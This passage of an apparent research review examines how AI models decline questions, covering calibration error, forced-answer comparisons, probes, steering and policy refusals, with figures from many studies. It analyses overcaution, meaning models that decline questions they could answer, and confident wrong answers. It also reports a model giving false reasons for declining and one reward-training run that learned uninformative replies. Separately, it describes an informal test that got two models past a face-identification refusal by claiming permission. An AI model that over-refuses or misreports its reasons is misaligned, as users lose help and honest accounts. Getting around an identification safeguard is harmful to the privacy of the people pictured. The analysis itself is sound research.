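Model A is right on 67 per cent of the questions it answers, but would have been right on only 25 per cent of those it declined. Model B would have been right just as often on the questions it declined as on those it answered, so its abstentions don't indicate which questions it would get wrong. The gap between the two shares, 42 percentage points for A and zero for B, measures how closely declining tracks the chance of being wrong. The table also gives the rate of over-abstention, which is 20 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, because they declined 20 and 40 of the 100 questions that each could have answered correctly.

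Many studies publish only totals, but these are enough for an estimate. If *F* is the share of questions the model gets right when it must answer, *C* the share it gets right when it may decline, and *D* the share it declines, then

accuracy on declined questions = (*F* − *C*) / *D*

For model A this gives (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.40 = 0.25, as in the table. The formula assumes that the model answers the remaining questions equally well under both prompts, which is only roughly true.

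Some forced answers are also correct by chance. This happens far more often with four options than in free-form text, so a fair interpretation of the gap has to account for the format.

### Expected calibration error

A cheaper approach is to ask the model how confident it is in each answer and check whether its confidence matches its accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, such as 80 to 90 per cent. For each bin *k*, they take the difference between the share of right answers and the average confidence, then average these differences, giving larger bins more weight:

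error = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers in the bin and *n* is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 95 per cent and gets 30 (50 per cent) right, a difference of 45 points. It gives another 40 answers with an average confidence of 65 per cent and gets 22 (55 per cent) right, a difference of 10 points. The calibration error is 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 10 = 31 points.

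A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model can decline selectively. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50 per cent confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help it choose which questions to decline. A badly overconfident model may still be able to decline selectively. If it reports 95 per cent confidence for every right answer and 91 per cent for every wrong one, a threshold of 93 per cent would separate the two perfectly.

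Researchers therefore also measure ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Stated confidence on cultural questions

The most direct evidence about culture comes from text-only questions. For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 1,064 short questions in 11 languages from local sources, then asked 21 models each question five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the free-form responses as correct, wrong or non-committal.

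Most models were correct on only 20 to 50 per cent of the answers for which they reported more than 90 per cent confidence. The table gives the calibration errors the paper reports for individual models, in percentage points, next to their main results, in per cent. The calibration error for GPT-5.2 is for a version labelled "high".

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
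| GPT-5.2 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 4.1 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 29.6 | 2.6 | 39.1 |
| Doubao 2.0 Lite | 38.3 | 59.8 | 1.9 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39.0 | 54.2 | 6.8 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-Next | 24.9 | 64.9 | 10.1 | 68.2 |

These errors are very large, and a user who relied on the models' stated confidence would often be misled. Gemini's error of 39.1 points is odd, however, because a model that is right 67.9 per cent of the time and always claims complete certainty would have an error of only 32.1 points. Either Gemini must also have been underconfident about many correct answers, or the calibration test used harder questions than the main results did.

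How the researchers chose the questions probably makes all the models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary cultural questions. During construction, the researchers tested each question on three models. If a model answered a question correctly in more than three of five runs, people reviewed it and could revise or replace it. This favours questions that models get wrong, including those they get wrong with confidence. The main text also gives no calibration errors for non-cultural questions, so it doesn't show whether these models are overconfident about culture in particular or about hard facts in general.

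Two versions of Claude behaved quite differently from the other models. Claude Opus 4.6 declined 17.8 per cent of the questions, and its successor, Opus 4.7, declined 38.8 per cent. Correct answers fell from 48.1 to 39.5 per cent of the questions, and wrong answers from 34.1 to 21.7 per cent. If Opus 4.7 had the same knowledge as Opus 4.6 and simply declined more, about 41 per cent of its extra abstentions would have replaced correct answers. If it had chosen the extra questions to decline at random, that share would have been about 58 per cent, which was Opus 4.6's accuracy on the questions it attempted. This suggests that Opus 4.7 was somewhat more likely to decline questions it would have got wrong, but the two models differ in other ways, and confirming this would require making the models answer the questions they declined.

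Forced answers would also help explain Opus 4.7's results by language. Its F-score was 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai, against 43.9 and 51.0 for Opus 4.6, although it did better than Opus 4.6 in Korean and Indonesian. The researchers interpret the low scores as a sign of uneven cultural coverage. But a newer model seems unlikely to have lost most of its predecessor's knowledge of China and Thailand, and it would get the same scores if it declined much more often in those two languages.

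The researchers also asked some models the same questions up to 32 times. Choosing the best answer to each question gave a much higher score than choosing the worst, so models often got a question right on one attempt and wrong on another. Whether a model would have answered such a question correctly is therefore a matter of probability, and a good test would force several answers to each declined question instead of one.

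### Stated confidence about pictures

Vision-language models have the same problem, to very different degrees. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their confidence on several tests, including VisualSimpleQA, the closest to cultural questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent and calibration error in points for seven models.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
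|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.6 | 8.5 |
| o4-mini | 66.5 | 6.9 |
| o1 | 70.6 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.1 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.6 | 37.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 44.0 | 40.2 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 39.3 | 47.6 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were almost equally accurate, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was four times as large, a gap that differences in knowledge can't explain. Xuan and colleagues attribute the better calibration of o3 and o4-mini to their training to work with the image while reasoning. These were the only two models trained this way, and both came from OpenAI, so something else in their training could be responsible. On a test of mathematics with diagrams, o4-mini's calibration error was 32.7 points.

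The calibration errors for VisualSimpleQA cover only the questions each model attempted. A model that declined whenever it was unsure would be scored only on its more confident answers, so the figures don't show whether models declined the questions they were more likely to get wrong.

Xuan and colleagues also gave models the same problems as pictures and as text. GPT-4.1's calibration error was 21.6 points with pictures and 13.1 with text, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's was 43.1 and 20.0. Most models seem not to have lowered their confidence enough to allow for the risk of misreading a picture. The exception was o3, whose error was 3.7 points with pictures and 8.1 with text.

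Training can reduce calibration error, but Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, question what models learn from it. They compared Qwen3-VL-4B with a version trained to report calibrated confidence, mostly on mathematical problems with pictures. They replaced each model's answer with a different one and asked for its confidence again. The reported confidence hardly changed in 58 to 72 per cent of comparisons for the original model and 78 to 89 per cent for the calibrated one.

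Next they hid the model's written reasoning from it. Confidence fell slightly as they hid more, then rose when they hid all of it. They also measured confidence just before and after phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck". In the original model, confidence moved by no more than 2 points on a 100-point scale in 78.5 per cent of cases, and neither model showed a systematic fall.

The third test is the weakest, because a model that writes "wait" and then confirms its answer has no reason to become less confident. The first is more convincing, because confidence that stays the same when the answer changes must depend mainly on the question. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can achieve a low calibration error this way, by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty.

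A model could learn that it tends to get the names of regional coffee pots wrong and decline such questions more often. But it would be at least as confident in "dallah" as in "jebena" when shown the same photograph, so it couldn't use its confidence to detect when it had confused the two.

Confidence scores computed from a model's output probabilities and internal state can predict errors better than chance, but they help users only if the model acts on them. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) examined seven such scores across four models and three tests. On unaltered images, the median AUROC of the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83 for every combination of model and test.

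### Evidence that abstention follows confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested in four phases whether language models act on their confidence. They used 1,000 text-only questions from SimpleQA, which they converted to multiple choice with four options.

In the first phase, the model had to choose one of four options. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on separate questions. GPT-4o got 63.7 per cent right, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90.

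In the second phase, the model could also decline to answer by choosing a fifth option. GPT-4o got 30.0 per cent of the questions right and 13.4 per cent wrong, and declined 56.6 per cent. Its confidence from the first phase predicted which questions it would decline far better than did the question's difficulty, its wording or the ease of finding relevant documents. A rise of 10 points in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points.

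The first phase required an answer to every question, so the missing cells of the two-by-two table can be estimated. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| GPT-4o | Answered | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when forced | 30.0 | 33.7 | 63.7 |
| Wrong when forced | 13.4 | 22.9 | 36.3 |
| Total | 43.4 | 56.6 | 100 |

GPT-4o was right on 69 per cent of the questions it answered, but it would still have been right on about 60 per cent of those it declined. It declined more than half of the questions it could have answered correctly. If it had declined the 56.6 per cent of questions in which it had least confidence, its accuracy on the rest would probably have been above 90 per cent, given how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o therefore tended to decline when it was less confident, but not consistently enough to be very selective.

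The prompt may partly explain this. It included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, along with the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A model that followed this advice could reject an option it rated as probably right.

In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B using the difference between its average internal activity on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence ones. The model abstained on 28.2 per cent of questions without steering, 7.0 per cent when steered towards high confidence, and 66.5 per cent when steered towards low confidence.

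This is strong evidence that the direction Kumaran and colleagues found controls abstention, but it is less clear that the direction represents confidence. They chose the two sets of questions by how far the model preferred its best answer to abstaining. The direction may therefore partly represent a readiness to abstain, which would explain why adding it changed how often the model abstained. In their statistical analysis, a shift in confidence accounts for 67 per cent of the effect, but their measure of confidence also includes the probability of choosing the abstention option, which is very close to the outcome it is supposed to explain.

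The intervention also did little to improve accuracy. Gemma was right on 59.2 per cent of its attempts when it answered a third of the questions, and on 53.7 per cent when it answered 93 per cent of them. It was therefore right on about 51 per cent of the questions it answered only in the second case, so it had given up about as many right answers as wrong ones by declining them in the first.

In the fourth phase, the prompt set a confidence threshold, from 0 to 100 per cent, below which the model should abstain. Raising the threshold made models decline more often, and confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they declined. But GPT-4o was too cautious. When its confidence was 80 per cent and the threshold was about 46 per cent, it should have answered, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer. Gemma barely responded to the original prompt, so the researchers wrote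 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. OpenAI's proposal to state a confidence target in test instructions depends on models following such thresholds more accurately than these models did.

Kumaran and colleagues found another possible reason for the weak selectivity. They also asked each model to rate in words how likely its answer was to be right. These ratings predicted correctness less well than the probabilities did, but they helped predict abstention in all four models even after controlling for the probabilities. If models decline partly based on a less accurate signal, they will decline more questions that they could have answered correctly.

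### When an "Unknown" option changes the answer

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, draw a less favourable conclusion from another text-only experiment. They gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion to mark true or false. Every problem had a definite answer, but when they added "Unknown" as a third choice, the models chose it 34.5 per cent of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points.

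The models got about 66 per cent of the declined problems right when asked them again without the "Unknown" option. An unrelated word worked almost as well as "Unknown". When the third choice was "Cerulean", one model wrote that it was using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". On questions with four ordinary options, adding "Unknown" had little effect, and models chose it between 0.2 and 7.4 per cent of the time.

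Ling and colleagues conclude that models imitate the surface pattern of abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty, but their figures suggest that the models declined more often when they were likely to be wrong. Without the option to decline, the models answered about 79 per cent of the true-or-false problems correctly. With it, they attempted 65.5 per cent of the problems and answered 59.5 per cent of all problems correctly, so they were right on about 91 per cent of those they attempted. Their accuracy on the problems they had declined was about 66 per cent in the rerun, or 58 per cent by the formula (*F* − *C*) / *D*. The gap is therefore between 25 and 33 points, much larger than GPT-4o's.

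Random guessing would score 50 per cent on these problems. If a model guesses whenever it can't work out the answer, a score of 66 per cent means it could solve only about a third of the problems it had declined, since 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66. Declining those was over-abstention, but the models couldn't reliably solve most of the problems they declined. They also chose "Unknown" more often as the problems required more steps, and much more often when it was the right answer.

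In both collections of problems, "Unknown" is also the standard label for a conclusion that the premises neither prove nor disprove. A model that chooses it may therefore be making a mistaken claim about the logic rather than declining to answer. This would explain why the models, when asked about their abstentions, attributed them to the problem rather than to their own ability at least 94.6 per cent of the time. It might also explain why the option had so little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where "Unknown" isn't a natural answer.

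The two studies don't really conflict. Kumaran and colleagues show that confidence helps determine which questions a model declines, and Ling and colleagues show that the available choices strongly affect how many it declines. A model can decline only when its confidence is below a threshold and still decline far too often because the prompt has raised that threshold.

### Training that rewards abstention

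If the threshold is in the wrong place, training might move it. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring encourages models to guess. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tried a reward that does not encourage guessing. Their method, Binary RAR, compares each response with documents from the web. A response earns 1 if an automated checker finds no contradiction between it and the documents, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" therefore earns as much as a correct answer.

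A model could collect the full reward by declining everything. To discourage this, the training subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

objective = average reward − *β* × (distance from the original model)

The penalty also helps explain why the abstentions might become selective. In an idealised version of this training, wrong answers disappear, and correct answers and abstentions keep their original ratio. If the model originally answered correctly with probability *c* and declined with probability *a*, it now declines with probability *a* / (*a* + *c*).

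Suppose the original model declines each of two questions 2 per cent of the time. If it answers the first correctly 60 per cent of the time, the trained model declines that question with probability 2/62, or about 3 per cent. If it answers the second correctly only 0.5 per cent of the time, the trained model declines that one with probability 2/2.5, or 80 per cent. So when the original model rarely declines, the trained model declines often only on questions the original almost never answered correctly.

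The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, and tested it on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure people, places and works. They prompted the model to write "I don't know" when uncertain. Before training, it rarely did so, and 71.2 per cent of its responses were wrong. After training, it declined to answer 55.2 per cent of the questions, and only 26.8 per cent of its responses, counting those where it declined, were wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3 to 40.2 per cent.

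When the prompt required a best guess, accuracy was almost the same before and after training, at 20.2 and 20.6 per cent. This suggests that the higher attempted accuracy did not come from learning more facts. These forced-guess scores complete the table, which again gives percentages of all questions.

| Qwen3-8B after training | Answered | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when forced | 18.0 | 2.6 | 20.6 |
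| Wrong when forced | 26.8 | 52.6 | 79.4 |
| Total | 44.8 | 55.2 | 100 |

The model would have got about 5 per cent of the declined questions right, compared with 40 per cent of those it attempted. It declined about an eighth of the questions it could have answered correctly, while GPT-4o declined more than half of its own. This is the best evidence here that a model can decline selectively when it lacks a fact. It also suggests that the original Qwen3-8B already had much of the information it needed but seldom used it.

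The 5 per cent figure is probably a little too low. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, the same calculation gives about 17 per cent for the declined questions, below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The model's answers must have varied somewhat between the two prompts. Even so, a modest error wouldn't remove a gap of 35 points.

The trained model still gave more wrong answers than right ones on PopQA, so it should have declined more often. The result also depends on the strength of the penalty. When the researchers weakened the penalty in one experiment, the model learned to earn the reward with short, uninformative replies.

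The result also doesn't carry over directly to photographs, which don't give the model an unfamiliar name as a warning. Ahmed and colleagues' training on images was less encouraging: on a separate set of yes-or-no questions about pictures, it raised abstention by 3.9 points and lowered accuracy on the questions the model still answered by 5.9 points. That accuracy should have risen if the model was declining the questions it was more likely to get wrong. However, they had trained the model to notice blank and mismatched images, not gaps in its own knowledge.

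### Refusals that follow a rule

A policy may also forbid a model from answering a question about a photograph even when its confidence is high. This matters for cultural questions because portraits made up roughly a quarter of the images in CUS-QA.

Such policies date from the first widely used vision-language models. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reported in 2023 that OpenAI was holding back face recognition because some jurisdictions require consent to use biometric data. OpenAI's policy researcher Sandhini Agarwal said the technology could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. OpenAI reported in its safety documentation for GPT-4V that it could make the model refuse more than 98 per cent of requests to identify people. The test photographs showed celebrities, members of Congress and private individuals.

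That rate describes one old model, and developers have since taken different approaches. Anthropic's documentation has stated that Claude refuses to name people in images, while Google's models have been more willing to do so. *Contrastive Privacy* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, when asked to identify the people in an obscured photograph that included Leonardo DiCaprio, named Nigel Farage and Tucker Carlson. It gave different names when asked again, so it was evidently guessing, but its reply contained no sign of doubt.

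Forcing a model to answer can show whether it declined because of policy or missing knowledge. In an informal test in 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both declined to name Barack Obama from a photograph. The tester then told them that they had permission to name people and had to begin with "The people in the image are". Both models then named Obama, as well as Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg in a street photograph whose subjects they had previously declined to name. For a picture of a man who isn't famous, GPT-4.1 first gave a nearly identical refusal, but under the new prompt it replied that it didn't know who he was.

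The reason a model gives isn't a reliable substitute for this test. Mistral Small 3.2 declined to name the same man on the grounds that it couldn't identify people in images, although it had correctly named Obama. *MMPB* (2025), a test of personalised vision-language models, reproduces GPT-4o's detailed explanation of its own evasive replies. The explanation attributes them to a safety policy that applies "even when confidence is high". This is plausible, but it is the model's output, not a statement from OpenAI.

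Counting policy refusals with other abstentions can make a model seem worse than it is at declining the questions it would get wrong. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 25 of which ask who is in a portrait. The model refuses all 25 as a matter of policy, although it could name 20 of the people. Of the other 75 questions, it answers 60 and gets 42 right, and declines 15, of which it would have got 3 right. On those 75 questions, it is right on 70 per cent of its attempts and would have been right on 20 per cent of what it declined, a gap of 50 points. Including the portraits raises the second figure to 23 out of 40, or 57.5 per cent, and shrinks the gap to 12.5 points.

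Some grading rules make this mistake unavoidable. The automated grader in *MultiPriv* (2025), a test of privacy risks in vision-language models, puts any explicit statement that the model can't answer in the same category as a privacy refusal. That is reasonable for measuring how often models disclose personal information, but researchers studying selectivity need a separate code for policy refusals. The simplest safeguard is to report questions about portraits separately from those about dishes, garments and buildings, where no privacy rule should apply.

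## Evidence from inside the model on what it knows and what it says

Making a model answer the questions it declined shows whether it was right to decline, but not why it did. With open models, researchers can also examine the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes an image and a question. Several studies find information there about whether a question can be answered, even when the model answers anyway. Most of this evidence concerns questions that nobody could answer from the picture, and much less concerns facts that a particular model lacks.

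### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model. The simplest kind takes the activations *h* from one layer and learns a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* from labelled examples:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

A high score might mean "unanswerable" and a low one "answerable". Researchers then test the probe on new examples, usually by measuring AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

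If a probe performs well, the information it relies on is present in the model, but the model may not use it. For example, if the photographs with a hidden coffee pot were darker than the rest, a probe could succeed by detecting brightness, which may have nothing to do with how the model decides whether to answer. Even when a probe detects the intended information, later layers may not use it.

The experiments on ambiguity and confidence also used steering, which tests whether the information affects behaviour. If adding the average difference in activations between two groups of examples makes the model decline more often, that direction can influence declining. The direction may still represent something cruder than a judgement about evidence, such as a tendency to apologise. A good steering study therefore also tests random vectors and counts how many questions the model no longer answers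 correctly.

### Missing evidence that doesn't reach the reply

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of items built from simulated physics videos. In each pair, only one item has a definite answer. In half of the pairs, the video is changed so that a wall hides the outcome or the video stops too early, for example before a die has settled. In the other half, the video stays the same but the question is faulty, for example because it mentions a ball of a colour that isn't there.

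Sixteen models answered in free-form text. When the prompt didn't mention declining, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort declined 10 per cent of the unanswerable items and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 30 per cent. Adding an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient raised these rates to 57 and 83 per cent. The two models declined only 1 and 4 per cent of the answerable items, and their accuracy on those hardly changed, so they could evidently tell many of the unanswerable items from the answerable ones. Some of the improvement may have come from making the task clearer, though. If a video stops before a seesaw tips, a model asked which side tips could reasonably take the question as a request for a prediction.

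Pramono and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-VL-8B to look for the distinction inside the model. They trained each probe on one kind of problem, such as hidden outcomes, and tested it on another, such as faulty questions about different scenes. This makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting a quirk of one set of videos. Across the 12 combinations, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 and averaged 0.79. The average was still 0.77 when the researchers repeated the test using only the unanswerable items that the model had wrongly tried to answer, so the probes weren't just detecting that the model was about to decline. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best of 37 layers for each combination and used the test labels to choose it.

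Steering changed how often the model declined, but not for the better. With the prompt that allowed "I don't know", adding the "unanswerable" direction raised abstention on answerable videos from 11 to 54 per cent, and subtracting it lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 67 to 32 per cent. With the original prompt, adding it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention only from 0 to 1 per cent. The paper concludes that the prompt determines whether steering affects abstention, and that models detect when a question is unanswerable but fail to express it.

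The evidence for that conclusion comes from two groups of models. The large commercial models improved greatly when they had permission to decline, but nobody outside the companies can probe them. The three models that the researchers probed improved much less. Permission raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention only from 28 to 39 per cent on unanswerable items, and from 1 to 9 per cent on answerable ones. Gemma 4 E4B's abstention rose from 43 to 76 per cent on unanswerable items, but also from 3 to 26 per cent on answerable ones. A probe could distinguish answerable from unanswerable items in these small models, but the models applied that distinction poorly even when invited to decline.

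*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) found a similar gap with ordinary photographs. Its test has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Eleven models first answered the questions directly, then judged in a separate run whether each question was answerable. The table gives the percentage of questions the models declined or called unanswerable.

| Models | Answering: unanswerable | Answering: answerable | Judging: unanswerable | Judging: answerable |
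|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | 11 | 0 | 78 | 23 |
| Three closed models | 16 | 2 | 95 | 32 |

He and Chen emphasise that the models rejected far more unanswerable questions when judging them, with the rate rising from 11 to 78 per cent for open models and from 16 to 95 per cent for closed ones. But when judging, the models also rejected a quarter to a third of the answerable questions. Subtracting these false alarms gives a fairer measure of how well the models separated the two kinds. This measure shows a smaller but still large rise, from 11 to 55 points for open models and from 14 to 63 for closed ones.

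In the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, activations during direct answering also separated the two kinds of question, with an AUROC of 0.90. The direction that worked best for judging worked almost as well here, so the same information seems to have been present in both tasks.

This study has an unusually good control for shortcuts. He and Chen trained probes on only the question or only the image, and both were right about half the time, as guessing would be. On MM-UPD, an older test, a question-only probe reached 90 per cent, so a model could do well without looking at the picture. In the new test, the information has to come from combining the question and the image.

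However, the signal did not carry over well to other tests. He and Chen trained the 3B model to write a one-letter decision, answerable or unanswerable, before its reply. The share of questions it correctly answered or declined rose from 57 to 86 per cent. On two other collections of unanswerable questions, the AUROC of its decisions was only 0.57 and 0.58. The AUROC of an earlier detector, LVLM-LP, likewise fell from 0.91 to 0.57 and 0.56. If the activations contained a general signal of whether a question can be answered, these methods should have transferred better.

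A correct decision to decline also doesn't guarantee a sensible reply. LVLM-LP chose correctly between answering and declining 81 per cent of the time, but only 26 per cent of its replies had the right content. When it detected an unanswerable question, it inserted the start of an apology and left the model to finish the sentence. The model often gave a false reason for declining.

### Answer probabilities and stated confidence

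A simpler internal measure is the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared this probability with the confidence that models state. Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM had to identify the dish in each of 100 food photographs from four options. Ferdous then degraded the photographs in 18 ways, such as blurring and darkening.

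SmolVLM rarely stated a usable confidence figure. Qwen2-VL did, but its average stated confidence stayed between 87 and 90 per cent in every condition, however many answers it got wrong. The table shows how well each measure separated Qwen2-VL's right answers from its wrong ones.

| Photographs | Wrong answers out of about 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
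| Unaltered | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Heavy motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Very low resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderately dark | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Heavy glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Very dark | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The answer probability scores far better in most rows, but those rows contain very few errors. For the unaltered photographs, an AUROC of 0.92 means only that the model gave its single wrong answer a lower probability than 92 per cent of its right ones. Ferdous calls the advantage statistically robust in four conditions, but three of them have one error each, and resampling a single error can't show how others would score. Neither measure worked well on the very dark photographs, the only condition with many errors. Accuracy there fell by 77 points, while the average answer probability fell by about 6.

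The title therefore claims too much. The study gives good reason not to rely on Qwen2-VL's stated confidence, and some evidence that its answer probabilities are more useful when the photographs are reasonably clear. The task resembles a cultural question because the dishes included pho and takoyaki, but the wrong options were picked at random from the other 100 kinds of food, so a model could often rule them out without being able to name the dish.

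### Failing to see, failing to recall and failing to know

Vo and colleagues' evidence bears much more directly on missing knowledge, because their original photographs of species, celebrities, landmarks and other subjects are clear and their questions have answers. To separate perception errors from missing knowledge, they tested whether a model recognised the subject, whether it then answered correctly and, if not, whether it could answer once the question named the subject. Models more often lacked the facts than failed to recognise the subject. The researchers also blurred and compressed pictures that a model had recognised until it could no longer recognise them, to create examples of failures caused by a poor image.

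A model that answered yes or no at random would pass the recognition test only one time in 16. But the false names came at random from the same broad type, such as other mammals, so a model could sometimes reject them without recognising the exact species.

The models answered some questions correctly only once they had the subject's name. This may be because the model identifies the subject in its later layers, too late for the processing that normally retrieves facts about it, according to two earlier studies that Vo and colleagues cite. One of those studies found that models answered better when they were made to name the subject first.

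The researchers then trained probes to predict the result of each test before the model wrote anything. They scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 for a perfect ranking. The chance score depends on how common the predicted outcome is, so each row of the table has its own. The figures are averages over the four models.

| What the probe predicts | Chance | Best probe | Probability of the model's answer |
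|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the subject | 74.5 | 86.7 | 77.2 |
| Whether it answers correctly after recognising it | 29.6 | 62.7 | 30.0 |
| Whether a fact is missing or only out of reach | 49.8 | 53.5 | 47.9 |

The second row is the most relevant to whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Although the pictures were clear and the model had passed the recognition test, its activations predicted fairly well whether it would answer correctly. The probability it assigned to its own answer was almost useless for predicting this, though the same kind of measure looked excellent on the food photographs. Multiple choice and small numbers of errors probably explain much of that difference.

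The probe may have learned to detect the kind of question rather than the model's self-knowledge. Some kinds of question are harder than others, so a probe could do well by distinguishing questions that ask for a year from those that ask for a country. In line with this, the probes for recognition transferred better from the celebrities and landmarks to the species than the probes for correct answers did. A fairer test would compare questions of the same kind about different subjects.

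The last row is barely above chance. These probes may help predict that a model will fail, but they can't reliably show whether it lacks the fact or has it and failed to retrieve it.

### Facts that models lack in two languages

A model can also answer wrongly because of the language of the question. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams, and translated each one into English. The test compares a model's answers in the original language and in English to find out whether the model lacks a fact or can access it in only one of the two languages. It uses only text and doesn't examine activations.

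One category covers knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as traditional instruments, home cooking and folk practices. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 75 per cent of these questions correctly in the original language and 63 per cent in English. Llama 3.1 8B did better in English, with 35 per cent against 30 per cent in the original language, but both scores were close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Asking only in English would underestimate what Gemini knows about these subjects.

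Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if their 23 models together do no better than chance in either language. About 13.6 per cent of the questions about regional facts were knowledge-dark, and in a few countries the share was more than 30 per cent. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares.

This definition describes the whole group of 23 models, most of which are small and only four of which are leading commercial models. A question that all four answer correctly in both languages would still count as dark if no more than one other model got it right, because 5 out of 23 is below 25 per cent. The condition can also miss facts that no model has. If all 23 guessed independently, they would do no better than chance in both languages only about 22 per cent of the time. Conversely, a mistranslation or an attractive wrong option could make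 a question count as dark even when models know the fact. The country pattern is therefore more informative than the exact percentage, but neither can establish that a particular model lacks a particular fact.

### How a model arrives at declining

The most detailed account of the decision to decline comes from text-only models. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with no known answer and questions whose supporting text lacked the answer. Just before the model writes its first word, every possible word has a score. The researchers subtract the best score among words that begin an abstention from the best score among all other words:

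margin = best answering score − best declining score

If the margin is above zero, the model starts to answer. On average, the margin's sign matched the full response 97.6 per cent of the time. The margin also helped distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was above zero for 27 per cent of the unanswerable ones.

The margin is very nearly the sum of contributions from the model's components. Nguyen and colleagues gave each component an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise the margin for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open or close every gate and noted which ones resisted. This typically left about 5 per cent of the components, which they call the commit-abstain circuit. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that favour declining. According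 to the paper, a model hallucinates when the later components are too weak to reverse the earlier ones' push towards answering.

The researchers tested this by making each set of components up to three times as strong, which mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. Strengthening the components that favour declining reduced wrongful answers from 30 to 20 per cent of the unanswerable questions, but raised wrongful abstention from 32 to 42 per cent of the answerable ones. Strengthening the components that favour answering had the opposite effect.

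Another result fits the account less well. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the parts that supposedly favour answering, the models answered more often, with 32 per cent of responses switching from declining to answering and only 3 per cent switching the other way. The margin also became much worse at separating the two kinds of question. They conclude that these parts help maintain the distinction. That seems right, but it means the circuit does more than set early parts that favour answering against late parts that oppose it.

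The individual contributions held more useful information than their sum. A small classifier that used them decided correctly whether to answer 81 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the models' own margins, and it cut wrongful abstention from 32 to 13 per cent. A classifier that used the same number of components from outside the circuit was right 69 per cent of the time. The models had therefore computed information that would have improved their decisions, but combined it badly. The study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as calling a jebena a dallah.

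### Different reasons for declining

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* examines whether declining works the same way inside a model when a question is ambiguous, unanswerable or harmful. For each reason, the researchers wrote pairs of questions that differ as little as possible. Removing the year from a question about the film *Casino Royale* makes it ambiguous, inventing a novel's title makes a question about the novel unanswerable, and replacing meal planning with lock picking makes a request for instructions harmful. The difference in average activations between the two versions, over 64 such pairs, gives a direction for each reason.

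In Qwen3-4B, the similarity between these directions (0 means unrelated, 1 means identical) was 0.19 for missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 for ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 for ambiguity and harm. These values are small, but two random directions with as many dimensions would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. The three kinds of declining therefore seem mostly separate, with something in common.

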